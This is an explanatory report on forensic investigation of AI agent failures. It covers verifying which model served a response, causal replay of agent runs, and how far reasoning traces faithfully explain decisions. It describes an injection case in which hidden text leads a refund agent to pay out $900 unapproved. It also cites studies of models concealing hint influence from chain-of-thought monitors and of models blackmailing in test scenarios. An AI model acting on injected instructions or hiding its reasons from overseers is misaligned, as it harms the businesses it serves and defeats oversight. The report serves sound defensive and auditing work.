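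*δ* = (*z*ᵥ + *T* · *g*ᵥ) − (*z*ᵣ + *T* · *g*ᵣ)

Here is an invented calculation for the refund agent at a temperature of 1, which treats each possible next step as a single token:

| Next step | Raw score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the refund tool | 2.00 | 0.48 | 2.48 |
| Ask for approval | 1.60 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Ask the customer a question | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

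The refund call has the highest raw score, but this seed produces the approval request. If the record shows an approval request, the score is 0. If it shows a refund call, the score is 0.02, and a small rounding difference on the provider's server could have reversed the order. A question to the customer would score 2.20, which is much harder to explain by rounding and would suggest a different model, seed or setting, or an altered record.

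A single high score is still weak evidence, because runs that follow the stated configuration occasionally produce one. Token-DiFR therefore caps extreme scores and averages over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three open models with 2,000 prompts, comparing runs that followed the stated configuration with runs in which they deliberately changed one thing. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens typically matched exactly.

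The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the altered system scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For compression to 4 bits, the AUC with 300 tokens was above 0.999, even on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. That figure covers all false alarm rates. When they considered only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, the AUC with 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

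An investigator may not have that many tokens. The compressed version of Qwen3-30B-A3B still chose the same token as the original 93% of the time, so a short output contains little evidence. The call to the refund tool might be about 30 tokens long, and the AUC at that length was 0.87. The reasoning trace could supply the remaining tokens, but only the provider can read it. Adding tokens from other requests made on the same day would test the service as a whole, and could easily miss a fault like Anthropic's routing error, which at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

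Results were weaker when the provider and the verifier used different hardware or software. On matching H200 chips, 99.9% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens agreed. The rate fell to 97% when the original run used older A100 chips, and to 95% when it used a different serving program. In the A100 runs, one honest token in a thousand had a gap larger than 4, almost twice the suspicious gap of 2.20 in the example. When the researchers counted runs on different chips as honest, the average score could no longer distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, though it still detected 4-bit compression. They reasonably left the other serving program out of their main results for this model, because its differences were as large as those of a form of compression they wanted to detect. An investigator who does not know what software the provider used therefore cannot count on the accuracy in those results.

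Token-DiFR would be most useful to providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 bugs as a motive, and they simulated a faulty sampler that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the top few. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected this fault with modest batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method's average score missed the subtlest version, but a variant that used only the rarest, largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, which a provider generates almost instantly.

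Outsiders can use this check on open models, and they don't need the seed if the temperature is zero. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's outputs were close to the full-precision reference. Cerebras's and DeepInfra's differed more, probably in large part because both used an older template for formatting messages. A large difference is therefore evidence of a different setup, but not necessarily of a worse model. A dishonest provider could pass the check by running the proper model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero.

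### Fingerprints, black-box tests and proofs

Customers of a closed model cannot use Token-DiFR because they don't have the weights needed for the recomputation. The main alternatives require different kinds of access and do not all prove the same thing.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, exact tokens, seed and sampling code | One pass through the model | The recorded tokens fit the claimed model and settings |
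| Activation fingerprints | Weights, exact tokens and fingerprints saved during the run | One pass, plus a little storage for each token | The claimed model processed this text |
| Black-box tests | Permission to query the service, and something to compare it with | Repeated queries | The service now behaves like the reference, or does not |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A published commitment to the model and a proof from the provider | Tens of times ordinary serving or more | The committed model computed this response |

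Activation fingerprints are compressed copies of the values inside the model. In Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider uses a random matrix to reduce thousands of these values to a few numbers, which it stores with the output. A verifier later recomputes the values, compresses them the same way and measures the difference. This detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, so one refund call would be long enough. A matching fingerprint for the $900 call would show that the model had processed those tokens, but it would not prove that the model had generated them, because the provider could have written the text itself and run it through the right model to get a valid fingerprint.

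Black-box tests can be run without the provider's help. They send many prompts to a service and compare the answers with samples from a known model. One such test, LLMmap, could tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries, according to *Referential Security*. It is harder to tell a model from a slightly altered copy. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that model equality testing, using an average of ten samples per prompt, had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions, so it missed a typical distortion nearly a quarter of the time. Customers of a closed model have no trusted weights to sample from, so they can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

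More importantly for an investigation, these tests check the service as it is now, not the output in dispute. They would help the refund company only if it had been sampling the model regularly before the incident. The company could then show that the model behaved differently on, say, Thursday than on Monday, and ask the provider what it had changed.

A zero-knowledge proof is cryptographic evidence that a computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one exact set of weights, and then proves that a response came from them. Until recently this was far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a figure of 803 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

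In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that works with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is done once per model. *Sable* (2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM, though FlashProve ran on a newer chip.

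The overhead is still about 72 times ordinary serving per GPU, so nobody is likely to prove every response, but an investigation needs proof of only one or two. In principle, a provider could publish a commitment to each model version and produce proofs only for disputed responses. It would have to publish the commitment before the incident, since otherwise it could commit to whichever model suited it.

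Song objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the result of an integer version of the model, while real services use floating-point numbers and round differently. When two tokens are nearly tied, the two versions can disagree, and an honest provider then cannot prove what it served. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, checks random samples of the real computation and allows for rounding. So far it has been practical only on small models or parts of larger ones, and a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model takes about 450 seconds.

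FlashProve-Next is good at catching a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, but it could easily miss a change in the refund call's amount from $90 to $900. With its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and Song states that the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

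### Whether any provider offers version attestation

Customers of the large closed models apparently cannot yet get proof of which version answered them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that someone querying a model today has no way to check this, and presents FlashProve as progress towards a solution rather than as a feature of Claude.

Some chips support hardware attestation, meaning they can produce a signed statement of what software they are running. This requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but Song objects that it shifts trust to the chip's maker and works only on certain GPUs. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, so attestation limited to those GPUs would cover only part of its traffic.

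A provider could also sign an ordinary receipt for each response. Song dismisses receipts because the signature comes from the party under suspicion. They would still have some value to an investigator, because a provider that signed a record at the time could not quietly change its account after a complaint. The contents would matter more than the signature. A receipt from August 2025 that gave only the name "Sonnet 4" would have been accurate but would not have helped find the routing error. A receipt that also identified the server group, software build and sampling settings would have let a customer separate the affected requests from the rest.

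Even perfect proof of which model ran would cover only part of the refund run. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs for language models cover the computation of a single model call, but a dishonest provider that also runs an agent's tools could invent their results. In the refund case, the company runs the order database itself. The provider could prove which model wrote the $900 call, but the company would have to show that the order record in the model's context was genuine.

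## Testing causes by rerunning the system with changes

The agent might have refunded this customer $900 even if the message had contained no hidden text. To find out, investigators can rerun the case without the text and see whether the agent still issues the refund.

Rerunning a system without a suspected cause applies the counterfactual, or "but-for", test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) states the test exactly, using the example of a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match and whether the forest burned, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough, then fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then fire = min(lightning, match). Suppose lightning struck and the arsonist dropped a match. To test the match,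 Halpern sets its variable to 0 and leaves lightning at 1. The wet forest then does not burn, but the dry forest still does. Whether the match counts as a but-for cause therefore depends on which equation describes the forest. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model fits the facts.

Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts unexplained factors, such as the dryness of the wood, into a background variable. For a language model, that variable would include the random draws that selected each token. Investigators of a hosted model rarely know those draws, so they have to rerun the case with new draws and count how often each outcome occurs.

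A single rerun without the hidden text gives almost no evidence about whether the text caused the refund. If the refund agent pays this customer in only 12% of runs with the text in place, a rerun would end without a refund 88% of the time even if nothing were removed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about reasoning traces in *Thought Branches*, since each trace is one of many that the model could have written. To measure the effect of a sentence in a trace, they regenerate everything from that sentence onwards 100 times.

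### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies this approach to whole agents. Shah's own example is a support agent that obeys an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The method represents a run as

*τ* = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

Here *s*₀ is the agent's starting state, each *a* is an action drawn from the model, each *o* is the tool's response, and *y* scores the outcome between 0 and 1. In the refund case, *y* could be 1 if the tool receives a request for a refund above $200 without an approval, and 0 otherwise. Shah prefers fixed rules like this one to a score from another model, which would add its own random errors.

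An investigator can intervene at any step in five ways. The agent then makes all its later decisions afresh.

| Intervention | What changes | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Nothing, except that the model decides again | Let the agent decide on the refund again |
| Force an action | What the agent does | Make the agent ask for approval, and see whether it pays anyway |
| Replace an observation | What a tool returns | Return an order with a refundable balance of $90 |
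| Edit the context | What the model has received | Delete the hidden text |
| Swap the model | Which model decides from that step on | Let a newer model take over after the order lookup |

Resampling a step without changing anything shows how much the outcome depended on chance at that step and afterwards. If the harm recurs every time, it was already very likely when the agent reached that step.

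Shah's program keeps the actions before a chosen step as they were, reruns the agent from there many times and calculates the share of bad outcomes. Here are some invented results for the refund case:

| Rerun from | Refunds without approval | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3, the decision | 12 of 100 | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Step 4, the refund call | 100 of 100 | 96.3% to 100% |
| Step 3, with the hidden text deleted | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |

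The Wilson interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed share *p̂* in *n* reruns, its ends are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simplest textbook interval would run from 0% to 0% when there are no refunds in 100 reruns, as if 100 reruns could prove that something never happens. The Wilson interval runs up to 3.7%.

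When the agent decides again at step 3, it avoids the payment 88 times in 100. Calling the tool again at step 4 always leads to the same payment, though someone reading the trace might blame that step because the money left there.

To find the decision, Shah picks the latest step at which resampling still has an effect, meaning that the confidence interval for the change in outcome excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, and here it is step 3. Picking the step with the largest effect would be unreliable, because a rerun from the order lookup in step 2 also repeats the decision in step 3. That rerun would give about 12 refunds in 100 even if the lookup were irrelevant.

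A weakness of this rule is that its result can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 reruns from step 4 ended without a payment because of a stray token. That effect would be tiny but statistically distinguishable from zero, so the rule would move the point of commitment to step 4. Investigators could avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

Resampling from step 4 may also be difficult. Steps 3 and 4 probably came from a single model reply, with the decision in the reasoning and the refund call after it. Resampling would require holding the reasoning fixed while the model writes the call again. The company has the reasoning only in encrypted form, so it would probably need the provider's help.

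Shah tested the method on artificial runs with known causes. In a three-step run whose middle step decided the outcome, the program identified that step and found no significant effect after it. This is a sensible minimum test, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah checked the method only on two synthetic models and did not report how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions.

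### A failure that needs two steps

Suppose the company adds a second agent to review refunds, so that $900 goes out only if both agents make a mistake. Both do once. When investigators resample either agent's decision, that agent repeats the mistake 30% of the time.

If they resample only the refund agent and keep the reviewer's mistake, the rate of bad payments falls from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.70. Resampling only the reviewer gives the same result. The two effects add up to 1.40, but resampling both agents lowers the rate only to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), a total effect of 0.91. The sum is higher because adding the results of separate tests counts some of the effect twice.

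The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total without double-counting. It averages each step's contribution over every order in which investigators could restore the original actions:

1. With both decisions resampled, 9% of runs end in a bad payment.
2. Restoring the refund agent's mistake raises this to 30%, a contribution of 0.21.
3. Restoring the reviewer's mistake as well raises it to 100%, a contribution of 0.70.
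4. In the reverse order, the contributions swap.

Each agent's Shapley value is the average of 0.21 and 0.70, or 0.455, and the two values add up to 0.91. Shah's second artificial test had the same total. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

Longer runs take a lot of computation to analyse this way. A run with 20 steps has over a million combinations of restored and resampled steps, and each combination must be rerun many times. Shah's program therefore samples random orders until it reaches a fixed limit.

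Some combinations are also unnatural. In the original refund case, if an investigator restored the $900 call but resampled the decision, the agent would in some runs decide to ask for approval and then pay anyway. A Shapley value based partly on such runs is hard to interpret, so the method suits separate agents better than neighbouring steps by the same agent.

### How likely it is that the hidden text was necessary

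Resampling located the decision, and the reruns without the hidden text suggest what lay behind it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to turn the two rates into a statement about cause. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. If *p*₁ is the rate of harm with the cause and *p*₀ the rate without it, then

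probability of necessity ≥ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Suppose the agent issues a refund in 12 of 100 runs with the hidden text and in 9 of 100 without it. At most 9 of the 12 refunds would have happened anyway, so at least 3 needed the hidden text. The bound is therefore 3/12, or 0.25, and the hidden text would be a poor explanation for the payment.

In the invented results, the agent never paid without the hidden text, so the bound appears to be 1. But if the true *p*₁ is at the bottom of its interval (7.0%) and the true *p*₀ is at the top (3.7%), the bound is only 0.47, just below "more likely than not". This calculation is cautious, since both rates are unlikely to be at these extremes at once.

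More reruns would help a great deal. With 24 refunds in 200 reruns and none in another 200, the same cautious bound is 0.77. With 120 refunds in 1,000 reruns and none in another 1,000, it is about 0.96. A company that stopped at 100 reruns could leave open a question that a few more hours of computing would probably have settled.

The bound requires no confounding, meaning that nothing else that affects the outcome varies with the suspected cause. Investigators can ensure this in a rerun by controlling whether the hidden text is present and keeping everything else the same. They can't assume it in the company's ordinary logs, because customers who hide instructions may also write angrier messages or order more expensive goods.

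Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar problem in a collection of recorded attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route. The high share therefore doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to these responses, and an adjusted comparison showed no clear difference.

Tian and Pearl's formula gives the exact probability, rather than a lower bound, only if the cause never prevents the harm. That condition may not hold here, because a model might detect the hidden instructions and refuse a refund it would otherwise have made. The formula would still give a valid lower bound. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range of possible probabilities further.

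A cause can be necessary for an incident and still rarely produce one. The hidden text led to a refund in only 12% of reruns. But at that rate, a fraudster who sent the same message 20 times would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one refund.

Even a probability of 0.96 describes the agent's tendency, not the original run. To get closer to that run, investigators would need to keep its random draws and change only the prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this by inferring random numbers that could have produced the recorded text, then reusing them with an altered model or prompt. The method relies on the Gumbel-Max trick, which Token-DiFR also uses to check sampled tokens.

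This method requires the model's probabilities, and its answer depends partly on an assumption about how chance enters the model. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that different assumptions can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. The Gumbel version keeps the original token whenever the change has raised its odds relative to the alternatives. That is a reasonable assumption, but no record of the refund could confirm it.

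### What an edit really changes

*Why did my model do that?*, an account of practice investigations into suspicious model behaviour, reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the best way to verify an explanation. It also warns that investigators may not know exactly what a change altered. For example, deleting the hidden text also shortens the customer's message and removes anything that made it look odd.

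Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe several controls that could separate these effects. In the refund case, an investigator could replace the hidden text with harmless text of the same length. If the refunds stop, the wording probably mattered rather than the length. The investigator could also insert the hidden text into ordinary messages to see whether refunds follow.

The apparent source of a text can affect a model's response as much as its content does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. This raised the rate at which models openly corrected the statements by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator who pastes the hidden text into a different part of the context may therefore be testing a different cause.

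The edit's position in the run also matters. Deleting the hidden text just before step 3 leaves the order lookup unchanged. If the text had made the agent look up a more expensive order, this test would miss that part of its effect. Deleting the text and rerunning from the start would include it.

Investigators with access to the agent's reasoning may want to change that too. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in scenarios where models blackmail someone or reveal private information. They either inserted sentences from elsewhere, including handwritten ones, or sampled alternatives from the model itself until one had the intended meaning. The inserted sentences usually had little effect on the final decision, while the sampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. So if an investigator adds "I should ask for approval" by hand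 and the agent still issues a refund, the investigator has learned little about whether that thought would matter.

When an investigator deletes a sentence, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the rest of the trace. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

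All of these comparisons assume that the rerun begins where the original left off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using tools that failed at random and a fixed program in place of a model. They restored 24 saved states whose hashes matched the originals. Yet nine of the restored runs differed from the live run when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 differed when it was 20%. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

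The snapshots did not include the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 runs matched. The earlier mismatches never changed the final result in this test, but they might with a model that reacts to each failure.

A company that uses a hosted model cannot expect reruns to match the original outputs exactly, because server load alone causes variation, but it can compare rates. For example, before investigating the $900 refund, it could rerun several hundred ordinary messages from its logs and check that the agent approves refunds about as often as it originally did.

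### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Hundreds of reruns take time and money, so developers often ask a model to read the transcript and say where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* using Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

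The benchmark defines a decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The experts applied this counterfactual definition by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reruns to label failed runs automatically. For each failed run, the software goes through the steps in order, has a model suggest a corrected action, reruns everything after it and labels the first step whose correction makes the run succeed. It also creates failures by inserting errors into successful runs. The researchers trained a small model on more than 2,000 of these examples. On Who&When, the model identified the correct step in about 21% of failures from the hand-built system and 37% to 43% of failures from automatically generated ones.

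The published procedure makes one rerun per corrected step, which could identify the wrong cause in a case like the refund. A rerun from the order lookup would avoid the payment about 88% of the time, even with a trivial correction, because the agent would also make the refund decision again. The software would then usually identify the lookup as the cause.

*CausalFlow* (2026) has a related weakness. It holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements leads to success. If a run had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, five replacements would produce at least one success 41% of the time. Shah's approach avoids both problems by comparing rates over many reruns.

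The best results from reading transcripts have improved considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards. In one example, one agent retrieved a correct film ranking, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists, so the final count was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified the comparison as the error. Its step accuracy on Who&When reached 52.7%. The same model got 17.9% when it read the whole transcript at once, and two other recent models did no better, so the gain came mainly from the method.

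DeFA reached 80.3% on text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which each run contains one planted error. But a planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple word-based classifier, given one step's reasoning at a time, identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of these systems, the agent's reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, so the error could usually be found without reading the text.

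Ordinary models did not seem to exploit that cue. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the faulty step, the two ordinary models they tested lost at most nine points of accuracy, while models trained on the benchmark's labels lost 31 to 99. DeFA uses ordinary models, so its score may well reflect real analysis, but the benchmark is not enough to establish that.

Natural failures are more relevant to investigators than planted ones. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao's word-based classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. However, simple cues can also do as well as a model on natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that, on the hand-built part of Who&When, a score based on signs such as error messages and repetition matched a GPT-4o judge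 at 17.2%.

Access to a model's internal values has not yet made it much easier to predict how a change will affect its behaviour. Anthropic gave models a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Models with tools for reading the original model's internal activity did no better than a model with only the transcript. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary internal representations separate root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent, and proposes a way to extract more from them.

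An investigator can still use a model's guess as a hypothesis to test. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model propose a faulty step, then edits the agent's instructions or plan at that step and reruns the system three times. The hypothesis counts as validated if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agent follows the edit in at least two reruns but still makes little progress.

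In one refuted hypothesis, the model suggested that an agent had failed because it could not find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open the file again made no difference. Across 99 tests on one set of tasks, the reruns validated 16 hypotheses, partially validated five and refuted 21. The other 57 were inconclusive, mainly because the agents did not or could not carry out the edited instructions.

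Ma and colleagues use "validated" generously, for two successes in three edited runs. They compare these runs only with the original failure, so an agent that succeeds in half of its reruns without any edit would also pass their test half the time. To show that an edit made a difference, investigators also need unedited reruns.

### When several causes would each have been enough

Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could have contained its own error. In the other five, more than one agent was at fault. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the low scores on this benchmark are due to uncertain labels.

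These uncertain labels may not have a single right answer. Suppose the customer's message contained both the hidden instructions and a visible threat to sue, and that either one alone always led to a refund. If investigators delete only the hidden instructions or only the threat, they still get 100 refunds in 100 reruns. Neither would count as a cause under the but-for test, even though deleting both stops the refunds completely.

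This case is like Halpern's example of a dry forest, where either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition counts each as a cause, because each would have made the difference without the other. Halpern also describes a degree of responsibility, 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the hidden text, *N* is 1 and the degree is 1/2. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before any one vote decided the result.

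Sometimes a second cause would have produced the same outcome if the first had not. Suppose an automatic process would have refunded the same order that evening if the agent had not already done so. The customer would have received $900 with or without the hidden text, so a test that checked only the end-of-day balance would find no effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this pattern preemption. Under Halpern's later definition, investigators may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If they hold fixed that the automatic process did not pay that day, the payment depends on the hidden text.

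Investigators have to define the outcome precisely, such as "an unapproved refund at 14:02" rather than "the customer got the money". They also have to test suspected causes together as well as separately. Testing every combination of two causes requires four versions of the case. Ten causes would require 1,024, so investigators have to use the timeline to choose the most plausible combinations.

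### Rare failures, simulated tools and retired models

Some failures are too rare to find by rerunning. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 runs, 100 reruns have only about a 1% chance of including it. Investigators would need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But a company that handles 10,000 similar messages a day would have about one such failure a day. An investigator who sees no failures in 100 reruns can conclude that the rate is probably below 3.7%, but not that the original event was impossible or that someone must have altered the log.

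With recomputation, investigators don't have to wait for a rare event to recur, but they get the probability of only one exact wording. Many other wordings would lead to the same $900 refund, so the probability of the refund could be much higher.

Reruns also need substitutes for tools that have real effects. The 200 invented reruns with the hidden text in place led to 112 refunds, which would have cost the company $100,800 if it had left the real tool connected. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. A simulated refund tool has to copy the real one's behaviour, including its errors and delays. If it always returned "success", investigators would not see what the agent does when a payment times out and would miss any duplicate refunds that resulted.

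The provider may retire the model version that made the refund. The company can then test only the successor, which may behave differently. A company that expects a dispute should therefore run all its tests while the old version is still available, including the controls and tests of less likely explanations.

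## What the model's own explanation is worth as evidence

The company could skip hundreds of reruns if the agent could explain why it paid the $900. Three kinds of text look like such an explanation: the reasoning the model wrote before the refund call, the provider's summary of that reasoning, and the answer the model gives when someone asks about it later.

### How each account comes about

The model writes its reasoning before the refund call and uses that text as input when it writes the call, so a sentence such as "this order qualifies for a full refund" can make the payment more likely. But much of the computation behind each token never appears as text. The model may give reasons for an action that was already almost certain, or leave out what made it likely. On simple requests it may write no reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

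At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary. The model that made the refund never receives it, so the summary can't have influenced the payment. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, warn that summaries can drop hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only remarks about formatting the answer. Summaries can still be useful, and Gruber and Hilgert found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive.

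Some newer Claude models also write progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. If the developer has turned on summaries, the log does not distinguish these notes from summarised reasoning, so an investigator could mistake a message to that person for the model's reasoning.

An explanation given afterwards is new text. If the company asks, "Why did you refund this order in full?", the model receives the conversation as context and generates a plausible answer. It has no stored memory of the original computation. If an investigator changed the amount in the transcript from $900 to $90 before asking, the model would probably explain the $90 refund just as fluently, even though it never made one.

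The model may not have its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from earlier turns, so they would have to explain the refund from the visible messages and tool calls. GPT-5.6 models and most recent Claude models do receive it by default. When the same model rereads its original context and reasoning, it also recalculates much the same internal values. Its explanation may then be better informed, but it is not guaranteed to describe those values correctly.

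### What a faithfulness rate counts

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals the cause of its answer, researchers need a cause they control, so they usually plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did influential early work on this problem in 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

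*CRoS* (2026) sets out the calculation. It plants hints that point to a wrong answer, in questions that the model otherwise answers correctly:

faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

The faithfulness rate excludes questions on which the model kept its original answer, so it does not measure how easily hints sway the model. Suppose one model follows the hint on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges it on 32 of those 40. Its faithfulness rate is 80%, and it has eight unacknowledged switches. Another model follows the hint on four of the 100 questions and acknowledges it once. Its rate is 25%, but it has only three unacknowledged switches.

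The rate also covers only the influence the researchers planted. Reasoning that acknowledges the hint may still omit other influences. Some switches may also be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. In *CRoS*, as in many of these studies, another model decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, which adds errors.

For an investigator, the rate matters most when the reasoning does not mention the suspected cause. Suppose the chance that the hidden text caused the refund is 50% before anyone reads the reasoning, and that the reasoning would mention the text only if it had an effect. If the model mentions such influences at a rate *q*, then after finding no mention, the chance falls to

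(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

That is about 17% with a rate of 80%, but 43% with a rate of 25%, where finding no mention is very weak evidence. Applying a published rate this directly isn't reliable, since rates from exam questions may not carry over to refunds, but the calculation shows how much the strength of this evidence depends on the model.

### Results for recent models

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested 11 models on 60 difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. Some versions of the questions included a wrong answer in the surrounding text as a hint. Others included a rule that the model had to work out to find the hinted answer. Dhoot counted how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

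With the simple hint, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, it was close to zero for most models and never more than 5 points. When models followed the complex hint, they generally wrote out the calculation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 first reached answer A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D."

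How often a model followed simple hints did not predict how often it concealed them. Gemini 3 Flash followed them most often but concealed them at an average rate. GPT-5.5 concealed them most often but followed them only moderately often. Dhoot does not state whether the text from GPT-5.5 and Claude was full reasoning or a summary. Their providers normally return only summaries, so some of the apparent concealment may have occurred because the summariser left out the hints.

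The refund decision is more like the simple hint, because the agent did not need to calculate anything to obey an instruction to refund in full. Written reasoning is least reliable for this kind of decision.

The final message to the customer may contain even less evidence than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open models with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the visible answer did not. In 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* found an extreme example in GPT-OSS-120B, whose reasoning mentioned the hint about 93% of the time while its answers never did. Longer reasoning was not consistently more faithful.

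OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has some of the most detailed results for a leading model. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol read another model's reasoning, its actions or both, and answer questions about what that model had done. For most lengths of reasoning, it was harder to tell from the reasoning alone what Astra had done than what Sol had done. Astra also tended to write less reasoning, and sometimes wrote none or almost none.

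On some tests, the gap remained even when Astra wrote more. OpenAI would change something in the task that measurably shifted Astra's answers, but Astra would give a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. Similarly, the agent in the refund case might write "the item arrived damaged, so a full refund is fair" even though it rarely pays damaged-item claims in full unless the message contains the hidden text. Investigators could detect the text's influence only by comparing refund rates with and without it, because this one trace would not show it.

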